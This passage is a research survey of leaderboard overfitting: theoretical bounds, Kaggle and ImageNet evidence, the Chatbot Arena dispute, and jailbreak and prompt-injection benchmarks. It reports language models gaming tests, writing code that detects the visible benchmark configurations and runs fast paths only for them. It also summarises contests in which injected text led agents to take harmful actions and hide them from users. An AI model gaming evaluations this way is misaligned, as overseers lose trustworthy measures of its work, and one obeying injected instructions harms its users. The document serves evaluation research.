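Organisers can add noise to scores or withhold them, but no rule for doing so that a computer can run in reasonable time will stay accurate against every entrant for an unlimited number of submissions. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved this in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, with a limit of about *n*³ adaptive queries for a test set of *n* items. Each query is a request for the frequency of some yes-or-no property in the population (for a leaderboard, the property is "this entry gets the item right"). Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to order *n*².

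This limit can't be much lower, because Dwork and colleagues had found an efficient method that handles about *n*² queries. It adds noise using tools from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without exposing individuals. For 1,000 items, *n*² is a million. The theorems leave out constant factors, so this is only a rough guide, but few leaderboards will receive that many submissions. Scores reported without added noise become unreliable much sooner, when *k* is a sizeable fraction of *n*.

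In Hardt and Ullman's proof, the entrant gradually uncovers the holdout set. The entrant designs each round of about *n*² queries as a fingerprinting code, a watermarking scheme for tracing pirated films or software to the people who leaked them. Accurate answers to these queries must depend on individual holdout items, so the entrant can use them to identify one item and leave it out of the next round. After nearly *n* rounds, only a handful of items remain unknown, and the entrant can easily find a query that the scoring rule will answer badly. Steinke and Ullman's codes adapt to the answers and can identify nearly all the items with about *n*² queries in total.

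The general theorem assumes that there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, called one-way functions, and most cryptographers believe there are. Hardt and Ullman's proof relies on encryption so that the scoring rule can't use the queries themselves to get information about the population. The proof needs no cryptography for scoring methods that *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) calls "natural", meaning that their answers depend only on the query's values on the sample items. An ordinary leaderboard fits this description.

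The theorems also require items that can vary in far more ways than the sample could cover, as images and prompts do. Steinke and Ullman showed that if each item has roughly *n*² yes-or-no features, even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the organisers.

A more doubtful assumption is that the entrant knows the population from the start and the organisers don't. An entrant who knew the population of jailbreak requests that well would have little reason to consult a leaderboard. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) removes this advantage by separating the analyst from whoever chooses the population. The original theorems are best read as limits on what organisers can guarantee against all entrants, and they provide little evidence about how far a typical entrant could inflate a score.

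### Why more classes help

Many classifiers choose among more than two labels, which makes their boards harder to overfit. With *m* equally likely labels, random guessing scores 1/*m*. Feldman and colleagues proved that an entrant who starts from random guessing can raise the measured score by no more than the larger of

√(*k* / (*mn*)) and *k*/*n*,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The square root is larger while *k* is below about *n*/*m*. In that range, an entrant on a ten-class board needs about five times as many submissions as on a two-class board to gain the same number of points.

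Feedback alone inflates a score less when there are many classes, partly because the scores of random labellings then vary less, so selecting the highest-scoring ones gains less. On 10,000 items, the standard deviation of these scores is 0.5 percentage points with two classes and 0.03 with 1,000.

Feldman and colleagues' efficient attack gained about √(*k* / (*m*²*n*)), which is less than their upper limit. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) describes an attack that closes this gap up to logarithmic factors. With one submission, the entrant gives every item label 1, keeps that answer if the score is at least 1/*m*, and otherwise gives every item label 2. With more submissions, the entrant divides the items into blocks and compares successive scores to learn which of the two labels is more common in each block. On 10,000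 items with about 100 submissions, the attack gains roughly 4 points with two classes and 1.8 points with ten.

Once *k* exceeds about *n*/*m*, an entrant does better by working out the labels of a small group of items and guessing the rest. Each submission then lets the entrant get roughly one more item right, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Feldman and colleagues had shown that this was possible, but their method needed a brute-force search over all labellings of the group. Acharya and Suresh found an efficient method that recovers one label at a time.

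### Robust accuracy

*Characterization of Overfitting in Robust Multiclass Classification* (Xu and Liu, 2023) extends this analysis to robust accuracy, the score that RobustBench uses. Perturbations can move an input by at most a distance *r*. The entrant knows the *n* test inputs but has no information about their labels, each of which is equally likely to be any of the *m* classes. The entrant submits *k* classifiers, sees the robust accuracy of each, and then produces a final classifier.

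Let *h* be the highest expected robust accuracy on the test set that any such entrant can reach. Without feedback *h* is 1/*m*, so *h* − 1/*m* is the overfitting that feedback alone can cause. For *k* below about *n*/*m*, Xu and Liu prove that

Φ × (1/*m* + *c*√(*k* / (*mn*))) ≤ *h* ≤ 1/*m* + *C*√(*k* / (*mn*)),

and for larger *k* that

Φ × (1/*m* + *ck*/*n*) ≤ *h* ≤ 1/*m* + *Ck*/*n*.

Here *c* and *C* stand for constants and logarithmic factors, which differ between the two lines. Φ is at most 1 and depends on *n* and the input distribution. Apart from Φ, these are the same rates as for ordinary accuracy.

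The proof turns robust accuracy into ordinary accuracy by replacing each classifier *f* with a second classifier, called a corrupted hypothesis. The corrupted hypothesis copies *f*'s label for an input if *f* gives that label throughout the surrounding ball of radius *r*, and otherwise returns a special symbol that always counts as wrong. Its ordinary accuracy therefore equals the robust accuracy of *f*. The upper limit then follows from the same count of score sequences that Feldman and colleagues used, since the special symbol can only reduce the number of correct answers.

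Proving the lower limit requires a working attack. Xu and Liu extend Acharya and Suresh's labellings from the test inputs to every possible input by giving each point the label of the nearest test input. This can fail when a test input lies within *r* of a boundary between two regions with different labels. The assigned label then changes inside the ball of radius *r* around that input, so the item counts as wrong whatever its true label.

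The factor Φ is meant to account for these failures, but its printed definition appears to be reversed. Xu and Liu consider the points that are equally far from their two nearest test inputs, which is where the boundaries lie. As printed, Φ is the smallest probability, over all possible sets of test inputs, that an input falls within *r* of such a point, in which case the attack may fail. The proof instead uses Φ as a lower bound on the probability that the label stays the same throughout the ball, in which case the attack works. The intended Φ is therefore presumably one minus the largest probability that an input falls within *r* of such a point.

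Two checks support this reading. First, if *r* is zero and the inputs have a continuous distribution, the probability of falling exactly on a boundary is zero. The printed Φ would then be zero and the lower limit vacuous, while the corrected Φ is 1 and recovers Acharya and Suresh's result. Second, Xu and Liu state that Φ falls as *n* grows, which is true of the corrected version because more test inputs create more boundaries.

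Even when corrected, Φ weakens the theorem considerably, because it multiplies the 1/*m* an entrant can get by guessing. With 10,000 items, ten classes and 100 submissions, the constants in the proof put the lower limit above the 10% expected from guessing only if Φ exceeds about 0.96. For smaller values, the theorem doesn't establish any overfitting.

For image boards, however, Φ is probably too pessimistic. If all the test inputs are more than 2*r* apart, any point within *r* of one input is closer to that input than to any other. The nearest-input rule then gives the same label throughout the ball of radius *r* around each input, so the attack loses no accuracy near decision boundaries. On the RobustBench board that allows changes of 8 steps out of 255, two images could interfere only if they differed by at most 16 steps in every pixel value, which would make them near-duplicates. On a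 board without such pairs, requiring robustness gives no protection against this kind of overfitting.

The constants also leave a wide gap between the upper and lower limits. For 10,000 items, ten classes and 50 submissions, Xu and Liu's upper limit on inflation is 13.7 points, while their lower limit is less than 0.3 points even if Φ is 1. A direct calculation for the block attack gives about 1.2 points. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how overfitting varies with *k*, *n* and *m* than for predicting its size on a particular leaderboard.

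### When entrants already know most of the labels

Assuming uniformly random labels amounts to assuming that the entrant knows nothing about them. Acharya and Suresh proved that an entrant can take any attack designed for random labels, shuffle the class names separately for each item, and get the same expected score on every possible set of true labels. The attack therefore works even if the real labels aren't random. But real entrants usually know something about the labels, and that knowledge changes both *n* and *m*.

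A good classifier labels most items correctly and can often narrow the rest to a few candidates. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest treating *n* as the number of items that are still hard and *m* as the number of plausible labels for each. They tried this on ImageNet, an image benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, starting from a model with 75.1% accuracy. Each attack used 5,200 submissions.

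| What the attack took from the model | Gain in measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its predicted probabilities for all images | 0.42 points |
| The same, but attacking only the 10,000 images with the least confident predictions | 1.44 points |
| The same 10,000 images, choosing only between the model's top two labels | 3.0 points |

A gain of three percentage points on ImageNet is 1,500 images, or 15% of the 10,000 under attack. Prior knowledge had reduced the problem from 1,000 classes to something closer to two. The gain still took a deliberate attack with thousands of submissions, and Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-meaning researcher would do anything similar by accident.

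The assumption fits robustness boards even less well. An ordinary classifier without any defence can usually label most of the test images correctly, and the hard part is keeping the right label when an attacker perturbs the image. An entrant who had the test images could label them with such a classifier, apply the nearest-input rule, and get high robust accuracy without using any feedback. On RobustBench, where anyone can run the evaluation privately, a cheat wouldn't need the leaderboard's scores. Xu and Liu's theorem describes how labels leak through robust scores, which is a different risk from a researcher gradually tuning a defence to a familiar test.

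### The same vote on an attack board

Attack boards have no classes, but an entrant can create a two-way choice on every goal. For example, suppose a board allows one attempt per goal, and two existing attack methods, A and B, each succeed on 40% of goals, independently of each other. Both methods then work on 16% of goals, neither on 36%, and exactly one on 48%. An entrant who tosses a coin to choose between them for each goal should get an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%.

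The entrant submits 100 of these random assignments and keeps the ones with above-average scores. For each goal, the final submission uses the method that appears in most of the kept assignments. The choice makes no difference on goals where both methods work or both fail. On the remaining 48%, only one method works. That method is the hidden label, and the majority vote picks it more than half the time.

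| Goals on the board | Expected ASR of the final submission | Expected ASR on fresh goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% | 40% |
| 200 | 50% | 40% |
| 50 | 58% | 40% |

Neither method has changed, and the entrant has learned nothing that would help with a new goal. Hiding the goals doesn't prevent this inflation. Feldman and colleagues note that attacks that treat each item separately don't need access to the items. Here, the entrant could submit code that makes an arbitrary but repeatable choice based on the wording of each request. The code would also run on new goals, but its choices there would be no better than chance.

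Trying both methods on every goal would give an ASR of 64% on both old and fresh goals, but it would take two attempts per goal. The voted submission gets part of that benefit while appearing to use only one attempt, because its extra attempts are in the 100 earlier submissions, which a table of final results would not include.

On a real board, results vary from run to run. If this noise is as large as the differences between the assignments' scores, it reduces the gain by about 30%, so the vote still works. More detailed feedback makes the entrant's task far easier. If the board publishes a result for each goal, the entrant can submit A everywhere, then B everywhere, and reach 64% with the third submission. Boards that report several criteria for each entry also give out more information per submission and need separate bounds.

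Choosing a method for each goal can also be a real improvement. If method A worked better on requests for code and method B on requests for prose, an entrant could learn that from the scores, and choosing by type of request would also work on new goals.

### What the bounds say about ordinary entrants

Most entrants submit changes they expect to help, rather than random guesses, and keep a change if the score goes up. The worst-case bounds cover any use of the feedback, including uses no honest researcher would think of, so they give the largest possible inflation rather than the usual amount.

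Real contests can show much less overfitting than feedback makes possible. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions to a public board with 3,600 items. On a two-class board of that size, one entrant could gain about 15 points by using all those submissions for a majority vote. But the contest's 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, by an amount that chance could explain. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than 100 Kaggle competitions, likewise found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

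In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) model this gentler behaviour using ideas from control theory to limit how an analyst responds to earlier answers. As these limits loosen, their error bounds go from the fixed rate to the fully adaptive one. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, satisfies their conditions in several settings, which may help explain why it overfits less than its constant use of feedback would suggest. But to apply these bounds to a leaderboard, organisers would have to know how entrants respond to their scores.

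Entrants can inflate their scores without intending to. Combining models by majority vote is a common and respectable technique, but an entrant who chooses the models by their leaderboard scores is carrying out a milder version of Blum and Hardt's attack. The models usually resemble one another far more than random labellings do, which limits the gain.

Attack boards are also easier to overfit than ImageNet was. They often have far fewer items, and an entrant choosing between two methods doesn't have to deal with many classes, which make ImageNet hard to overfit. In the example with methods A and B, an entrant could gain about 9 points on a 50-goal board with only 20 scored assignments.

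## How much overfitting have public machine learning competitions shown?

Public competitions have shown much less overfitting than the worst case allows. Most of the evidence comes from Kaggle, because its contest format makes overfitting measurable. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for every item without knowing which part it belongs to, and they see only their public score until the contest ends. The private score then determines the winner. Since entrants get no feedback on the private items during the contest, those items act as fresh data from the same source, and the public score minus the private score estimates the overfitting gap.

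### Public and private scores on Kaggle

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy.

They first plotted private against public accuracy for every submission. If entrants were overfitting heavily, their later submissions would keep improving on the public items but not on the private ones. In all but one of the 34 contests, the two scores rose together and stayed close to equal. The exception was a contest on detecting surfaces with a robot, whose organisers confirmed that they had not split the data at random.

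The contest with the most submissions received 35,247, scored on 249,344 public items. On a two-class leaderboard with that many items, a majority vote over 35,247 random labellings would gain about 8 points. But the contest's actual public and private scores stayed close, even among the leaders.

Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so the researchers also looked at only the top 10% of submissions by public score. They found some small gaps. In a contest run for the insurer Allstate, public scores were about a point better than private ones. In a speech recognition contest, the leaders did about a point better on the private items. That contest had 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public items, or nearly eight per item, which in theory is more than enough to make the scores meaningless. But the submissions came from many separate teams that didn't see one another's predictions,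 so each team had far fewer than 24,263 answers to work with.

Finally, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce. They held each submission's total number of mistakes fixed and calculated how often a random split would give a gap as large as the real one. In most of the four busiest contests, large gaps were more common than chance predicts. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, which is the order that adaptive overfitting would produce. But picking entries by their public score also favours lucky ones, even if nobody adapted. With nearly 200,000 test items, even a gap far too small to matter is statistically significant. Some mild overfitting probably occurred, but it didn't change which submissions were among the best.

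In five of the 34 contests, the average gap was more than about two points. One was the robot contest, and the other four had very little data. One of those had 90 public items, two had 100 and 209 private items, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these gaps as adaptive overfitting, partly because they shrank among the very best submissions. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set. But theory predicts the most overfitting on small test sets, and we can learn little about it from these few noisy contests.

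The 86 contests with other scoring rules looked similar, but Kaggle had released too little detail about them for the researchers to separate overfitting from chance.

### New test sets for old image benchmarks

ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of labelled photographs, had no private test images to serve as a check. By 2018, researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). They then extended the work to ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They drew new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested models from a decade of research. In this second study, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and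 by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%.

A fall of that size could come from overfitting, chance, or a difference between the old and new images. Chance can be ruled out, since with 10,000 new ImageNet images it should move a score by no more than about a point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if tuning had caused the fall, they should have lost more accuracy. Instead, they lost less, and the ranking barely changed. For each extra point of accuracy on the old test set, models gained about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

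The figure of 1.7 overstates the robustness of the newer CIFAR-10 models. The best one fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its errors, while an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, which only doubled them. Recht and colleagues found that their results fit better on a probit scale, which accounts for accuracy being capped at 100%. On that scale, the two models' accuracies fell by almost exactly the same amount. So the best model may not have been any more robust than the early one, but it shows no sign of more overfitting.

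The researchers blame the images instead. They had asked online workers which candidate photographs matched each label and recorded the share who selected each photograph. They then built three correctly labeled ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs.

| How the researchers chose the images | Average share of workers selecting each image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the selection rates of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
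| Any image that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor choice about which images to include therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, more than the whole fall on ImageNet. A difference in the images could plausibly have caused that fall, but this result doesn't show what the difference was. The original images had an average selection rate of 71%, and models did worst on the new set that came closest to that rate, so something else must have made those images harder.

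Recht and colleagues also couldn't rule out that tuning had caused about the same loss of accuracy in every model, which would leave the ranking unchanged. To test that, they would have needed images that the creators of ImageNet had set aside at random from the start. Kaggle's private items were set aside this way, and they show little sign of such a loss.

### Why has there been so little?

One explanation is that models resemble one another. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. With this much agreement, the gap that luck creates between two scores is about a third smaller than it would be for unrelated models, so the four-point bonus for the best of 100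 equally good defences would shrink to about 2.5 points.

Automated search can also produce very similar models. Mania and colleagues ran a program that uses earlier results to choose later neural network designs. Twenty of its networks, picked at random, agreed on about 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with the roughly 94% expected if their errors were independent.

Similarity between models probably doesn't fully explain why researchers have caused so little overfitting. If models are fixed in advance, the standard bound already allows about 257,000 of them to be tested on the ImageNet test set with no score likely to be off by more than a percentage point. Taking similarity into account makes that number about four times larger. But these figures don't cover researchers who use earlier test scores to choose their next model. For them, the paper's improved bound requires similarity among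 all the models they might have submitted, and the experiments measured only some of those.

A second explanation is that feedback is less useful when there are many classes, as Feldman and colleagues proved. This may well have protected ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The explanation is weaker for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and has probably had more tuning than ImageNet, yet shows no more sign of overfitting. It also doesn't explain the Kaggle results, since 40 of the contests used AUC, a score normally meant for two-class problems.

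Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may protect benchmarks unintentionally by responding only to clear improvements. Someone who forgets every entry that fails to beat the record learns little from those entries' scores, whereas overfitting by majority vote requires remembering the scores of many mediocre entries. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test, because nobody records how entrants use the scores they see. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to choose between this explanation and another, that ordinary training methods produce too few different models for one to fit the test set by luck.

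Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations apply at once. Large test sets must also have helped limit overfitting, since three of Kaggle's four busiest accuracy contests had more than 50,000 public items. Kaggle's rules must have helped too, because entrants gain nothing from a high public score if the private score decides the prize.

### Entrants who exploited the scores

Entrants can deliberately exploit the visible score when it decides the ranking. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, reached fourth place out of 848 in the first stage of a Kaggle contest on cancer screening without training a classifier. The contest used log loss, which penalizes a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it is. Entrants choose how confident to be about each item, so a single score can reveal information about several labels.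 Whitehill used this to work through the test items in small batches and ended with a perfect score.

The numerical precision of the submitted probabilities limits how many labels one score can reveal. In simulations, Whitehill also recovered labels from a plain accuracy score computed on an unknown part of the test set. The remedy is to rank contestants only on items that the returned scores don't cover. Whitehill's result proves that an entrant can extract labels from scores, but it doesn't show how many entrants have done so.

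Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, is a more disputed case. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that a few companies could test many unreleased variants on the site and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for vision models. They also counted ten from Google and none from academic labs.

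Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of those variants, so they had to estimate how much private testing raises a model's score. Their simulations aren't much help, because the result depends on how much they assume the variants differ, and the paper's figures are inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20.

Their experiments on the live site are more informative. They submitted one model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

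LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped. By its analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and this advantage fades as new votes arrive. It also said that any company may test variants, and that it had tested nine for Cohere, where most of the paper's authors worked.

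The criticism stands even though the margins overlap, because a company that picks its best score benefits from this random variation. The two sides' numbers also disagree less than the argument suggests. Margins of about 20 points, as in the experiment with identical models, imply a standard error of about 10. At that level of noise, the best of 27 identical models would gain about 20 points on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points for the best of 50 implies a standard error of about 5, which would take roughly four times as many votes. Luck alone therefore probably gave a company with 27 variants between 10 and 20 points. That is far less than 100, but enough to overtake several models on a crowded leaderboard. Real variants also differ in quality, so part of any further gain from choosing the best one would be genuine.

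LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test several variants and see the results privately, but the score of a model tested before release is marked as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) asked for more disclosure, with a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

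Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck on a model's ranking, but not the effect of tuning the model to voters' tastes. The Llama 4 entry that ranked highly differed from the version Meta released. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the leaderboard's operators described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". New voters with the same tastes would favor it again. Similarly, testing an attack on new goals doesn't reveal whether it succeeds by exploiting the judge that scores it.

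Singh and colleagues also trained a model on data from the site. When this data made up 70% of the training mixture, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

### When language models write the entries

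A score can also mislead when nobody intends to exploit it. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors, with 10 tasks from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography.

1. The model received a working program and a description of the task, which required the program to handle any configuration, such as any problem size.
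2. It wrote a revised version, and the test software measured that version's speed and correctness on a few visible configurations, usually three.
3. The software kept the revision only if the visible score improved, and gave the model detailed results for the next round.
4. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final program on a held-out configuration that had played no part in the search. It might have a new size, different arithmetic or differently distributed data.

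The prompts contained no instruction to game the score. Of the 65 completed runs, 53 produced a win, defined as a program at least 5% faster on the visible configurations. Of those 53 wins, 16 (30%) failed on the held-out configuration because the program gave wrong answers or was no longer meaningfully faster than the original. With only 53 wins, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 44%.

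| Cause of failure | Number | Example: speed relative to the original program |
|---|---|---|
| The model optimised the program for the visible configurations and left it correct but slow on others | 9 | 8.14 times on visible, 0.90 times on held-out |
| The program had an error in a part that the visible configurations never used | 2 | 36.5 times on visible, wrong answers on held-out |
| The method suited the sizes or data in the visible tests | 3 | 6.87 times on visible, 1.02 times on held-out |
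| Benign: the held-out configuration left no room for improvement | 2 | 1.40 times on visible, 1.01 times on held-out |

In many of the nine cases in the top row, the program checked which configuration it was running and used a fast method only for the visible ones. Opus 4.7 labelled one of these methods "the benchmark case" in its explanation. In another program, which had no such check, Opus rewrote a routine that the visible configurations used three times per thread, and the program ran twice as fast. The held-out configuration used the routine 15 times per thread, which overloaded the processor's fastest memory and cut the speed to a third of the original.

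In the two benign cases, the original program already moved data about as fast as the hardware allowed on the held-out configuration, so the improvement, though real, could not show up there. Excluding these two, 14 of the 53 wins (26%) failed because the program fitted the visible tests too closely.

The descriptions of three cryptography tasks accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and in four runs the model passed by writing a special method for that configuration. Gallego counted these four runs among the 37 successes, so the 30% failure rate understates how often the models tailored programs to a test.

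To measure the effect of the disclosure, Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the revealing text and once without it. Four of the nine programs written with the text had a special method for the held-out case, and the same four model-and-task pairs produced no such method without the text. The overall pass rate hardly changed, with seven of nine programs passing with the text and eight of nine without it. In the most striking case, GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the original speed on the held-out case when the model had seen the text, and at 0.68 times when it had not. Gallego concludes that the disclosure had hidden a failure to generalise. That may be right, but each model attempted each task only once per condition, and on the same task the other two models failed with the text and passed without it.

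Hiding a configuration also helps little if the model can guess it. In one of the runs without the text, GPT-5.5 still wrote a special method for the held-out size, which is a common standard in cryptography. It had optimised the other sizes too, so the program did well.

Gallego's 30% reflects both adaptive overfitting and a change in the data, much as in the ImageNet study, because the held-out configurations differed from the visible ones by design. The evidence about causes is better, because each grade comes with specific code or measurements that others can check. A language model assigned the grades, and a second one, which hadn't seen them, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. When Gallego repeated three of the Opus runs, one success recurred, another did not, and one failure recurred for a different reason. Another set of runs could therefore give a noticeably different rate.

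The study also weakens the idea that people protect a test by responding only to improvements. Gallego's software kept only improvements, and the programs still overfitted, although the models also received detailed results for every configuration. Gallego proved that a search using only which of two programs scored higher can still inflate its score at the √(*k*/*n*) rate, if a program can recognise which test item it is running on. In a simulation of the most favourable case, six comparisons on 48 items inflated the score by 14 points on a 100-point scale. Drawing the held-out configuration from a very large range of values prevents overfitting by programs that look for particular values, but not by methods that merely suit the visible data.

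### Do these results apply to attack boards?

None of these studies examined a leaderboard for attacks or measured robust accuracy on fresh images, so we can only infer how much robustness leaderboards overfit by comparing their conditions with those in the studies. The comparison gives reason to worry about small leaderboards. Roelofs and colleagues recommended 10,000 items and treated a contest with 90 public items as an outlier, while the jailbreak benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues has 50 items.

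The risk of overfitting also depends on the kind of entry. Ordinary training gives a researcher no easy way to add a special rule for one test image. An attack method is often a program or a language model that takes each goal as input, so it can treat every goal differently, as Gallego's programs did with configurations. This ability matters more than automation, since the automated search that Mania and colleagues studied produced networks that were nearly alike.

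Attack leaderboards can also differ from Kaggle in what they reward. If a leaderboard ranks entrants by the same score it shows them, as Kaggle does not, an entrant can win by overfitting, and people skilled at finding weaknesses may well find some in the scoring. Contests that pay for individual breaks are less vulnerable to overfitting, because a confirmed break is real however the attacker found it.

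The Kaggle results are therefore a good reason to trust an attack board that ranks entries on a large private set of goals from the same source. They give little reason to trust a high score that an automated search reached by repeatedly testing on 50 visible goals. Gallego's experiment is closer to that case, so some of the gains are likely to disappear on new goals.

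## Do attacks tuned on a benchmark work on new goals and targets?

Researchers who report that an attack "generalises" may mean that it works again on the same goal and target, on the same goal with a new target (which security researchers call transfer), or on a new goal with the same target. For example, a jailbreak that works for every goal on one model but fails on all other models generalises to new goals but not to new targets.

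The result also depends on whether researchers reuse the text of an attack or the method that generated it. Most large studies resend the exact text of a successful attack, which is known as replay. Attack leaderboards often rank methods, which can generate a different text for each goal and target. A method may therefore still succeed on a new model where its saved text fails.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested whether tuned attacks work on new goals and on new targets. In its benchmark, Security Arena, one language model attacks another in battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees how the target responded to its earlier attempts, while the target starts afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in 21 scenarios. The attackers won 7.9% of battles against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini.

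The researchers then took the inputs from 62 winning battles and replayed each set unchanged, in the same scenario, three times against each of the three targets. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time against the original target, but only 11.8% of the time against the other two. Inputs that had beaten one model were therefore about as likely to beat another as a new battle was to succeed, which happened 11.4% of the time on average.

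### Running the same attack again

A third of the replays against the original target failed, although neither the attack nor the target had changed. Chance explains much of this, because a language model's response varies from run to run and the researchers chose these battles because they had succeeded. Suppose 1,000 attack texts each have a 10% chance of working. About 100 will work the first time, and only about 10 of those will work when replayed. The other 90 will fail by chance rather than because of overfitting. The replays also used a conservative success criterion, which may account for some of the failures.

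Small changes in wording can also determine whether an attack works. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes an open contest that the cloud computing company ran on Security Arena in early 2026. About 9% of the winning attacks were nearly identical to one that failed, sometimes differing by a single word.

The rerun rate is the right baseline for judging transfer. Success falls by 88 points, from 62 out of 62 on the original target to 11.8% on the new one. About 33 of those points are also lost when the attacks are rerun on the original target, and the change of target accounts for the other 55.

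A loss of that size is unsurprising, because the attackers had fitted their inputs to one target. In a separate test on three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while one that could not see them won none. This fitting happens within a battle, so a poor transfer rate is not evidence of overfitting to a leaderboard.

### Transfer in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

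In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured transfer on a larger scale after a public contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI companies and the AI institutes of the UK and US governments. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a job, such as managing email or fixing code, and let the participant write one piece of the outside material the model would read. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took a specified harmful action and then hid this from its user.

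The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four pilot scenarios, participants broke Gemini at least once in all 37 remaining scenarios and Opus in 13.

Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran each attack once on the contest models and two others. This test changed only the target. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken.

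| Model the attacks originally broke | Attacks replayed | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus, 1% on Sonnet, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks usually transferred from strong models to weak ones, but seldom from weak to strong. The same was true in Security Arena, where inputs that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 replays against Gemini, while inputs that had worked on Gemini succeeded in 6 of 114 against GPT-5.4.

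Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness. Easy scenarios could also explain the pattern, because the Opus attacks come only from scenarios in which somebody broke Opus, and most attacks may work on most models in those scenarios. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare attacks that broke strong models with attacks that broke weak ones in the same scenarios.

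They also warn that participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on others, which may inflate the transfer rates. If someone breaks five models with almost the same text, the data will contain five separate successes, each of which seems to transfer to the other four models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a few people's habits could have had a large effect.

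### The bias in a set of successes

The replayed set contained only attacks that had already succeeded somewhere, so the targets look weaker in the replays than they did in the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of contest attempts and 45% of replays, and Opus failed in 0.5% and 2.5%.

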